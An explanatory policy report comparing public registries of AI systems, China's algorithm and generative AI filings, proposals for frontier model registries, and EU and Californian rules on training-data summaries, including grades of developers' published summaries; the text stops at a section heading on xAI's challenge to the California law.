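Suppose a company sells a program called ClaimRank, which scores each housing benefit claim from 0 to 100 for the risk of an incorrect payment. A city runs it on 20,000 claims a year, and its staff check the 1,000 with the highest scores. They suspend payment during the check, which can take four weeks. They find a problem in 220 of the 1,000 claims. From random checks, the city estimates that 400 of the 20,000 claims have a problem, so ClaimRank misses about 180.

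In the EU, ClaimRank would very probably be a high-risk system, because Annex III includes software for assessing eligibility for public benefits. It also profiles people, so the company could not claim an exemption. The company would fill in Section A and the city Section C. A British city would not have to register the system but could use the UK template.

| | EU database | UK template |
|---|---|---|
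| Identity | Company: ClaimRank and the company's address. City: its own address and a link to the company's entry | The city, its benefits team and the head of benefits; the company, its role and the type of tender |
| Purpose | Ranks claims by risk of incorrect payment | The same, with expected savings, the previous process and alternatives such as random checks |
| Data and logic | Income, rent, household and changes of address; a statistical model produces a score | The same, with sensitive attributes such as disability, the type of model, and the source and gaps of the training data |
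| Scale | No field | 20,000 claims scored and 1,000 checked each year |
| Performance | The company's test results, in the instructions | "95.2% accurate" |
| Human oversight | The oversight the company recommends, in the instructions | An officer reviews each selected claim after two days' training |
| Risks | Summaries of the city's two assessments | The city's assessments, main risks and measures against them |
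| Appeals | Only if a summary mentions them | Claimants can ask for a review within a month |

The 95.2% accuracy figure is correct but misleading. ClaimRank classifies 19,040 of the 20,000 claims correctly, counting the 220 problem claims it selects and the 18,820 sound claims it leaves alone. But 98% of claims are sound, so a program that selected none would be 98% accurate. It is more useful to know that 780 of the 1,000 people whose payments the city suspends have a sound claim. ClaimRank still does better than random selection, since 22% of the claims it selects have a problem, compared with 2% of claims chosen at random. The UK template lets the city publish any of these figures. A field for the share of checks that found nothing, which the city already knows, would be more informative.

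A claimant whose payment has stopped would learn from the EU database that the city uses ClaimRank, roughly what data it uses and which risks the city identified. Article 27 of the Act makes complaint arrangements part of the fundamental rights assessment, so she would also learn how to complain if the city includes them in its summary. From the UK entry, she would learn that an officer makes the decision and that she has a month to ask for a review. Neither entry would show whether ClaimRank selected her claim, or why.

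The EU database makes it easier for a journalist to compare cities, because every public body that uses ClaimRank has to link to the company's entry. The journalist could look for other cities with the same software and ask each of them for its results. The UK entry gives more detail about one city, including that staff check 5% of claims and that the city considered random checks. It gives only one accuracy figure, so the journalist could also ask how many checks found nothing.

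An inspector in the EU would get the name of someone who can answer for the system, the instructions for using it, which can be compared with actual practice, and the company's signed declaration that ClaimRank meets the Act's requirements. The certificate fields would be empty, because companies that sell benefit software assess their own compliance. The inspector can demand the full technical documentation. The UK entry contains more about the model and its data, so it is more useful for finding what might be wrong, but it doesn't include a declaration that the tool meets a legal standard.

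### A short version and a long one

The UK template has two tiers of detail, a summary for the public and a longer record for experts, and anyone can read both. The idea of two tiers came from a public engagement study, according to the UK government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021).

Tier one has four fields: a name, a description, a web address and an email address. Under the guidance, each answer should be no more than a couple of sentences, written for someone with only a basic idea of what an algorithmic tool is. Tier two has more than 40 fields. For each model, registrants fill in a separate set of technical fields and a separate set of fields about the data behind it. The UK government estimates that most teams take three to five hours to write an entry once they have gathered the information.

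The division into tiers reflects how much technical knowledge readers are likely to have, which is a poor guide to what they need. The fields on human review and appeals are in tier two, alongside the model architecture. If the claimant read only tier one of the ClaimRank entry, she would miss the one-month deadline. Departments that follow the guidance already write the section on decision-making for a non-technical audience, in about 150 words, so they could move it to tier one without rewriting it.

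The American inventory also lets agencies report routine software collectively. OMB lists 20 common uses that qualify, such as transcribing meetings, generating code and unlocking phones by facial recognition. This keeps the inventory shorter, but the list also includes sorting and prioritising incoming emails, which resembles what the British letter scanner does with post. An agency must still report any high-impact use individually, so the amount of detail again depends on how the agency classifies its own software.

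### Entries closed to the public

Article 71 of the AI Act makes most of the EU database public, but Article 49(4) puts high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section open only to the Commission and certain national authorities, normally data protection authorities.

ClaimRank could belong in this section if the example were slightly different. The Act's definition of a law enforcement authority includes any body that national law entrusts with public powers to detect or investigate criminal offences, and benefit fraud can be a crime. If the city's investigators had such powers and the company sold ClaimRank for their investigations, the company could argue that ClaimRank belongs under law enforcement. The claimant and the journalist would then see no entry.

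An inspector who opens the closed section would also see less about a police system than any member of the public can see about a program that filters job applications. Closed entries contain the provider's details and the system's name, purpose, status and countries, but not the data and operating logic, the certificate, the declaration of conformity or the instructions for use. A public body that uses such a system gives its contact details and a link to the provider's entry, but omits the summaries of both impact assessments. If a provider claims an exemption, its closed entry omits the condition on which it relies.

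When a provider tests a high-risk system in real-world conditions before launch, only authorities and the Commission may read the test's registration unless the provider agrees to publish it. Article 49(5) sends critical infrastructure systems to national registries but does not specify who may read those registries.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, do not automatically have access to the closed section. But under the European Union's 2026 amendments, they can obtain any documentation they need through the authority that supervises the system, which must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. This documentation could contain far more than a registry entry. However, a commission must know or suspect that a system exists before it can ask about it, and a registry is supposed to provide that information.

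### Withholding case by case

Britain and the US decide what to keep secret system by system, and where possible field by field. Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), a department imagines that it has written a full entry and that someone has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. If the department would release the whole entry, it publishes everything. If it would black out some parts, it removes those parts or makes them less specific. If it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing, which the government expects to be rare.

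Departments should first try to give less detail, such as by describing the type of data instead of naming each source. If they have to withhold all the information in a field, the policy recommends writing "EXEMPT" in it, followed by a reason. One of its model answers is "EXEMPT: National security". In the other, the department explains that details of the datasets could help malicious actors evade the tool and endanger the UK's defence capabilities, and cites the relevant section of the Act. Departments may use the shorter answer, although the longer one gives critics specific claims to dispute.

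The Ministry of Defence must follow this process like other departments, whereas the US inventory excludes the Department of Defense. US civilian agencies report all their uses of AI to OMB but may remove some from the public version, for example when a freedom of information exemption applies. If only certain details are sensitive, agencies must publish the rest. They may not withhold a use merely because the public does not deal with it directly, or to hide inefficiency, violations of law or embarrassing facts.

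An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum risk management practice for a high-impact use, for example because the practice would seriously impede critical operations. OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of each waiver. If the use is secret, they must still publish how many secret uses have waivers and how many requirements they have waived for each. An outsider could learn, for instance, that an agency has two secret uses with waivers, one of which lacks three of the standard safeguards, which is enough for a member of Congress to ask about it. According to the guidance's table of deadlines, the Department of Defense must publish its waivers even though it is exempt from the inventory.

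The UK government's guidance for the template recommends that public bodies complete an entry even when they cannot publish any of it, but the public does not learn how many unpublished entries there are.

### Do the reasons for secrecy hold?

Governments give three main reasons for restricting entries: people might game the system, attackers might exploit the information, and suppliers might lose trade secrets.

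The risk of gaming is serious for some fields and small for others. If ClaimRank raises a claim's score after several changes of address, a fraudster who knows this can stop reporting moves. Knowing the share of checks that found nothing, the officer's role or the appeal deadline would not help him. The UK government similarly advises departments to be careful with technical design and data, but notes that information about the wider decision process may still be safe to publish. Even exact criteria can be harmless. DUO publishes its €5,000 threshold for passport alerts, and a debtor who wants to get below it has to pay some of the debt, as DUO intends.

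The security argument is strongest for critical infrastructure, where naming a product may help someone plan an attack. Secrecy also harms the public less there, because software that balances an electricity grid does not usually make decisions about individuals. For other systems, the UK government calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence". In its view, if the general information in an entry could endanger a tool, the tool probably has vulnerabilities that need fixing anyway.

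Trade secrets are a weak justification for the EU's closed section. The company that sells ClaimRank to a benefits office must publish its instructions for use, and a company that sells similar software to the police has no greater commercial interest in secrecy. The British exemptions policy warns departments against using commercial confidentiality too broadly and says that suppliers who want government contracts should be comfortable with this level of openness.

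The main objection to restriction is that it hides the most coercive uses of AI. A person can often avoid a city's chatbot, but not a border check or a police investigation, where a mistake can make someone lose their liberty or their right to stay in a country. People subject to these systems may also find it hardest to learn about them by other means. Secrecy rules are only part of the problem, because the UK repository has few police entries mainly because police forces do not have to file. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, answering a freedom of information request, reported that it had received just two entries from British police forces and had published both.

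Other governments' practice weakens the case for withholding entries from the public across whole policy areas. The Dutch registry has a public entry for the foreign ministry's visa profiling, and the US inventory includes law enforcement uses and the planned tool for assessing federal prisoners. The officials responsible evidently thought they could describe these systems without defeating their purpose. They may have left out sensitive details, as the British and American rules allow. Article 49(4), by contrast, closes an entry because of the system's policy area, even if publication would do no harm.

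It is even harder to justify keeping information from the authorities who can open the closed section. Fear that criminals will game a police system is a reason to keep the public out, but not a reason to withhold a summary of the system's data protection assessment from a data protection authority. One possible defence is that a central database with details of police software from every member state would attract hackers, and that authorities can request the documents individually. This could justify leaving out the operating logic. But a short summary of the risks to people's rights would be much less useful to an attacker, and it would help authorities decide which systems to inspect first.

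The EU could publish the number of closed entries for each country and policy area, a version of the American counts that would reveal nothing about an individual system. Neither Article 49 nor Article 71 requires this. The Dutch visa system will probably have to be in the closed section by August 2030, the deadline for older systems used by public authorities. Article 49(4) applies only to the EU database, so the foreign ministry could still keep the system's public entry in the Dutch registry.

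## Registration as a condition of release

In the EU, a provider must register a high-risk system before selling it, but does not need an authority to accept the entry. In China, a company must wait for the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), to accept its filing before offering a chatbot to the public. Requiring acceptance before release gives companies a strong reason to file. It also lets the authority withhold acceptance until the company changes how the model behaves.

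China has three filing routes, and only one of them clearly works this way.

### The algorithm filing

The oldest route dates from March 2022 and covers algorithms that recommend, rank, filter or generate content, or that dispatch workers such as delivery riders. Companies must file if their service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" (DigiChina's translation of the rules, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). The rules define neither phrase, but the phrases evidently refer to services that could influence what many people think or bring them together to act.

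The company has ten working days after the service starts to submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. If the file is complete, the CAC or its provincial office must accept it within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the entry. Missing material is the only ground for refusal in the rules. As written, the rules therefore let a company launch before it files. The need for a number before launch comes from later practice with generative AI.

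The company must display the number on its website or app, with a link to the entry. If it fails to file, the authorities may issue a warning and order it to correct the failure. In serious cases they can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The fine is trivial for a large platform, but a suspension could be very expensive.

China's regulator receives much more than it publishes. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) looked at the first thirty public entries, which were usually a single page with six short answers. The microblogging platform Weibo explained that it ranks trending topics by adding their popularity in searches, discussions and shares, then multiplying the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". An outsider could have guessed most of that. Sheehan and Du worked out from screenshots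 in the registry's user manual that companies also name each training dataset and its source, declare any use of biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. The companies do not seem to submit their code.

### The generative AI filing

The text of China's 2023 rules on generative AI created no new procedure. Article 17 requires a security assessment and the same algorithm filing as before (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023, AGORA's English version). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) nevertheless introduced a second procedure. Bit Wise reconstructed it in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk, from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. According to the lawyers, a company first makes the algorithm filing, which is largely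 a formality, and then a much harder filing if its product generates content for the public. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Fangda Partners, still describes two filings, one with the central CAC and one with its provincial office.

The 2023 rules apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that use the technology only internally. Bit Wise's industry contacts say officials interpret "public" fairly broadly and may include some products meant only for businesses.

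For this second filing, the company submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also opens test accounts for the provincial office so that officials or their contractors can question the model before launch. If they are not satisfied with the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. The interviewees disagreed about whether provincial offices run the tests themselves or only pass the documents to Beijing.

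Since November 2025, a national standard has set out what companies should check. It lists 31 risks, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be free of them, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Eight of the risks are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image. The others include discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and invasions of privacy. Companies should also have at least 2,000 test questions and 10,000 blocked keywords, and should update the keywords every week.

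The 90% rule gives every risk the same weight. A model could pass with 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000, whether they defamed a private citizen or promoted separatism, although officials may not treat all risks equally in their own tests. A company cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question, because the standard also calls for at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs".

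The public learns little more than that a service has passed. The test results and the company's documents stay with the authorities, whose staff must protect trade secrets. The authorities do not publish unsuccessful applications either. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models and that about 45% had completed the filing. The developers of the rest could have been waiting for a decision or have given up. Some may never have applied, since academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may not have planned to offer them to the public.

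### Registration for services built on a filed model

The third route is for applications that directly call a model with a completed generative AI filing, usually through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. If a travel agency's chatbot passes customers' questions to Alibaba's filed model and displays the answers, the agency only has to register the chatbot with the local internet office. The agency needs the full filing if it fine-tunes a model on its own brochures or runs one on its own servers, according to AppInChina's commercial guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?*

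The most recent official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), does not specify what a company must submit for this registration. It requires live applications to display the name of the model they use, with its filing number or a "launch number", in a prominent place or on the product page, so users can see whose model is answering them.

The notice reports totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by the end of October 2026. The earlier figures in the table also come from the regulator and are cited in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and AppInChina's guide.

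| Total by | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In 2025, 446 services completed the full filing and 330 applications took the lighter route of registration. In September and October 2026, registrations outnumbered filings by 224 to 133. Each filed model gives other companies one more way to avoid the full procedure, so registrations may well keep growing faster than filings.

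### Registration or licensing?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy quoted by Bit Wise disagree about whether these procedures amount to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many AI firms now merely register their security assessments with local offices and do not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had made registration more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

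The legal texts support Zhang's view. The 2022 rules require officials to accept any complete file, and the 2023 rules deal with permits in a separate article. But Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, at least on the generative AI filing, because officials test the model before launch and can keep it offline. One lawyer pointed out that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust its model and try again. That may not help a company that has to keep trying, because it has neither an approval nor a formal refusal to challenge.

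Apple's experience also fits Sheehan's reading. In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the *Financial Times* that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with local firms, but a simple one if they used Chinese models that already had approval (reported in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China*, 2024). This difference in treatment suggests that the CAC does more than record entries. On 15 July 2026 the CAC listed Apple Intelligence among seven AI services for phones. The notice, reposted in Sina's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), uses the ordinary word for filing, while Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) called it regulatory approval. Apple's service will draw on models from Alibaba and Baidu, according to a source cited in Chakraborty's *Apple Clears Regulatory Step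 for Intelligence Rollout in China* (2026).

Zhang's description fits the algorithm filing and probably the lighter registration, which relies on tests the underlying model has already passed. The generative AI filing works as a licence, though it isn't called one. But most of the evidence about how officials handle it dates from 2024, and the procedure seems to have become more predictable since. Companies can now follow a published standard, and in February 2026 Beijing officials announced that they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

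### What outsiders have learned from the lists

The public entries are brief, but together they form a national list of generative AI products, which few other countries have. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* combined the algorithm filings for generative tools with the generative AI filings and counted 3,739 tools in April 2025. About 2,000 companies had registered them, and the number of tools was growing by 250 to 300 a month. State-linked organisations held roughly 22% of the entries and foreign companies 0.5%. Of the 13 foreign multinationals on the list, only the design company Canva had registered a tool for business customers. The others, such as IKEA with its shopping assistant, were adding AI to things they already sold in China.

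The number of entries a company has is a poor guide to its importance, because a company with many subsidiaries and apps files many times. Alibaba had 66 entries and DeepSeek had three. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and once for business clients. The lists also leave out each tool's industry and whether its owner is linked to the state, so the analyst had to add both. The analyst used DeepSeek's model to sort the tools by industry, with a human check of 500 results, and automated searches of state databases to identify state-linked owners. Those shares are therefore approximate. The entries don't show how well a tool works or how many people use it.

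### Registries of frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Proposals to register them are meant mainly to inform governments that these models exist, and they leave the decision to launch with the developer.

Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly made an early proposal in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) that developers register the largest models with a government office, so that officials would know what companies were building before deciding how to regulate it. Hadfield developed the idea with Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser and Deric Cheng in *AI Model Registries* (2024). Their registry would collect each model's architecture, size, training compute and training data, with safeguards for sensitive information. They would enforce registration mainly through injunctions and a rule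 that third parties may use only registered models, and secondarily through fines.

The rule for third parties resembles China's lighter registration. A bank or software company that is allowed to build only on registered models will ask its supplier for proof of registration, so every customer helps enforce the rule. This gives developers a strong reason to register, because losing all their business clients would hurt them more than a fine.

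The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. A company may therefore have to give notice while it is still training the model. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides, but it does not need the Commission's acceptance before launch. For high-risk systems, the provider itself decides whether an exception applies.

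Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no deadline for the first version and does not specify what each entry should contain. A company that builds on one of these models could still learn from a list of names alone that its supplier has extra safety duties.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, registers developers instead of models. Large frontier developers will have to file a disclosure statement about themselves with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

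Some US bills of late 2026 go further than any of these schemes. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, and two rival proposals would also let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A notification duty only requires a developer to submit accurate information, whereas under an approval regime the developer must also satisfy an official that the model is safe enough, and it bears the consequences of any delay or doubt.

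### Early sight of models, and its price

The main argument for registration is that governments cannot supervise models they have not heard of. Before the algorithm registry, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know", in Sheehan and Du's words, and even a rough outline of the main algorithms showed them where to ask for more information. Officials also need the expertise to use this information. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance staff had to explain their algorithms to the CAC using metaphors and simple language. A frontier registry would have far fewer entries, so a small expert team could read each one carefully.

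Registration also makes enforcement easier. To act against an unregistered service, an authority only has to show that the entry is missing, which is much simpler than proving that a model has harmed someone. The Chinese authorities can cancel an algorithm filing that a company obtained with false documents. Services must display their filing numbers, so users and competitors can spot and report a service without one.

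Delay is a problem mainly where someone has to accept the entry. The officials responsible for the process report an average wait of two months, which is a long time in an industry where companies replace their models several times a year. Apple waited far longer, though finding Chinese partners must have taken part of that time. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch abroad first or concentrate on business customers, so strict rules for services offered to the public could lead companies to use AI where the regulator sees less of it. A notification duty like the EU's avoids most of this problem.

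The risk to trade secrets depends on what the registry collects. Knowing that a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations helps a rival little, but a file on its architecture and training data could be valuable, and a registry would keep such files from several competing developers in one place. McKernon and colleagues propose safeguards to protect this information. Collecting less would be safer still, but officials would have less information if something went wrong.

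Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is a poor measure of danger. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens comes to 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold. With one trillion more tokens it reaches 1.02 × 10²⁵ and its developer must notify the Commission, although the two models would probably behave almost identically. A developer can also make a small model much more capable by training it on the output of a larger one. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, which partly corrects for this, but it first has to learn about them from someone other than the developer.

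The most serious objection to pre-release registration is that governments can use it for political control, as China does. A company there has to supply its list of blocked keywords, and officials then question the model through test accounts before the public can use it. Everyone interviewed for Bit Wise expected these tests to focus on content. Officials could use the same accounts to check whether a model helps people build weapons, but the 31 risks in China's standard have no separate category for that.

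In a democracy, the law could limit officials' power to refuse registration by specifying the grounds and setting a deadline for the decision. China's 2022 rules set both limits, allowing officials to refuse only incomplete files and giving them 30 working days to decide. But within about two years, the same regulator was holding back chatbots until it approved of their answers.

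## Registries and disclosure rules for training data

Chinese developers name each training dataset and its source in their algorithm filings, but the regulator does not publish that part. The EU and California instead make developers publish summaries of their training data on their own websites. Neither keeps an official list of these summaries, so anyone comparing them has to find them one by one.

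Datasets are harder to register than systems. Suppose a baker posts a recipe on her blog, with a friend's photograph and comments from readers. Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies much of the web, saves the page in one of its snapshots. A research group takes the snapshot, removes duplicates and pages in other languages, and releases the rest under a new name. A company mixes that release with news articles it licensed and pages it crawled itself, filters everything again, and uses an older model to rewrite some of it as questions and answers. The recipe may now be in the company's training data several times, in different words and without the baker's name. It is unclear which of these collections should have a registry entry, or who should file it.

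Ownership is just as complicated, because the baker, her friend and her readers each own the copyright in part of the page. The research group may put a free licence on its release, but it can license only its own work of compiling and filtering. The company at the end of the chain may not know whose material it has.

A developer may prefer not to disclose its training data because a list of sources shows rivals what to collect and gives copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that copyright cases against AI developers have given them a reason to stay opaque.

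There are three main ways to disclose training data. Developers can publish summaries on their own websites or file notices with a central office. The people who compile datasets can also document them in a shared catalogue, so that whoever reuses a dataset knows what is in it.

### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The form for it is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers of open-source models have to complete it too, and it covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. The required detail depends on where the data came from:

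- **Public datasets.** The provider names and links to each "large" one, and describes the rest in general terms. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind (text, images, audio or video) used for training.
- **Data licensed from rights holders.** The provider states that it has such licences and for which kinds of content, without naming the other party.
- **Other private datasets.** The provider names the main ones if they are publicly known and otherwise describes them.
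- **Websites the provider crawled.** The provider identifies its crawlers, describes their behaviour and the kinds of site they visited, gives the dates, and lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **User data.** The provider states whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and describes those services.
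- **Synthetic data.** The provider names the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and gives information about any others.

Providers also report the total amount of each kind of data, but only by choosing one of three ranges. The middle range for text, 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, spans a factor of ten thousand. Providers do not have to disclose the mix of sources. The final part of the disclosure covers how they respect opt-outs from data mining and remove illegal content.

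Under the domain threshold, a large company that crawled 2 million domains would have to name 200,000 of them, while a small company with the same crawl would have to name 1,000. The baker's blog would probably be too small for either list. If she had posted the recipe on a big blogging platform, she might find the platform listed, but she could not tell from that whether the company had copied her page.

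Providers can also avoid listing domains by using a public dataset, because the domain rule applies only to pages that they crawled themselves or had someone crawl on their behalf. A provider that took a page from Common Crawl reports Common Crawl as a public dataset and names no domains. If it identifies the snapshot it used, outsiders can still check which pages were in it.

The 3% threshold is based on a dataset's size, which can be a poor guide to its importance. A provider with 10 trillion tokens of public text datasets has to name only those with more than 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 books, at 130,000 tokens each, comes to 26 billion tokens, or 0.26% of the total. The provider could cover it with a general description, although novelists would care about it more than any other dataset.

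The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can check whether a summary follows the template and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It does not check whether a provider used a given work. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began.

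### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI that the public can use, including free services and anything released since the start of 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses twelve topics. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) sets out these topics, and the table groups them and compares them with the EU template.

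| | AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and of the top crawled domains |
| Purpose | What the data does for the system | Purpose of the crawlers only |
| Amount | Number of data points, as a range if necessary | One of three ranges for each kind of data |
| Content | Types of data | Types of content and languages |
| Copyright | Whether the datasets include protected material or are all in the public domain | Measures to respect opt-outs |
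| Licences | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Whether it has licences from rights holders |
| Personal data | Whether there is personal information; whether there is aggregate consumer information | Whether the provider used its users' data, and from which services |
| Processing | Whether and why the developer cleaned or changed the data | Removal of illegal content |
| Dates | When collection took place and whether it continues; when the developer first used the data | Crawling period and latest date of collection |
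| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it | Names of the models that generated it, if on the market |

California's question about copyright is almost useless for a company that trains on the open web, though it sounds tougher than anything in the EU template. Nearly every such company would have to answer yes, which wouldn't tell a baker whether her recipe was used. The EU template's domain list is cruder but more useful, because the owner of a news site can look for the site's name.

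AB 2013 sets no penalties. Popular AI reports that the state will probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition to enforce it. AB 2013 has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models, but it exempts systems used only for security and integrity or for flying aircraft, and military systems available only to a federal body.

### What developers published

In the first months of the EU duty, leading developers published almost nothing that resembled the template. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began, and Google launched Gemini 3 in November. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, both companies described the training data very briefly in the documents accompanying the models, much as they had for earlier versions. This had not changed by the following spring, when the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers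 are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) suggested that companies were exploiting the gap between the start of the duty and the start of enforcement.

The first Californian disclosures were on time but lacked detail. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic gave broad descriptions without details of particular datasets. OpenAI's disclosure covers all its systems together. It groups their data into public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018.

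Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, made the first systematic attempt to grade the EU summaries. In January 2026 they searched the websites, model repositories and technical reports of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries. They found four from smaller developers and, in the repository of Microsoft's Phi-4 model, a file with a structure similar to the template.

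They broke the template down into 242 checks, such as whether the provider's name is there and whether its contact details are. Each check is scored 1, 0.5 or 0 and weighted by importance. The averages give one score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find it, understand it and act on it). Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the template's question about using public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

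These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form, which can differ from how much a reader learns. Bria AI received full marks for transparency on public datasets after reporting that it had trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little. The researchers also scored optional fields as if they were mandatory, so a low grade does not prove a breach of the law. They had only the documents and could not check the answers against the training data. They were also not neutral about how much providers should disclose. Mozilla funded the study and employs Gahntz, who, according to Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, had earlier contributed to a policy brief behind a more detailed template. Still, anyone can check the individual marks against the summaries, and the gap between Apertus and Phi-4 is too wide to depend on the choice of weights.

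The number of summaries rose sharply around the time enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 on 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By 2 December the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80, and the researchers thought another 46 models needed a summary but had none. Fourteen of the 46 were Google's. Google's figure is debatable because the company publishes single documents for whole families of models, and the rules allow one summary to cover several models if its content would be identical.

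The researchers had graded 64 of the 80 by then. The table gives a selection.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |
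| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

Developers with little to hide about their training data tend to produce good summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues noted that three of the first publishers were small organisations that already valued openness about data. But these organisations' summaries show that a provider can complete the template properly without a large legal department.

In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the domains it crawled, the most useful item for a website owner. Most reported using Common Crawl but did not identify the snapshot, so outsiders do not know which one to search for a given page. Site owners need a crawler's name to block it, but some companies, including Mistral, did not name theirs. Some answers were too vague to rely on, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content.

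Even finding the summaries took a lot of manual searching. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Blankvoort and colleagues had already recommended that the AI Office host all the summaries on a central portal with an online form, which would turn them into a registry. The Commission had written in 2025 that it aimed to offer the template as an online form. Meanwhile, the Lab's list serves as an independent register that depends on a few researchers.

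The Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. They included companies that had published no summary or had not answered informal questions. Companies that fail to answer can eventually be fined. In August the Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December its list also included ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

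### xAI's challenge to the California law

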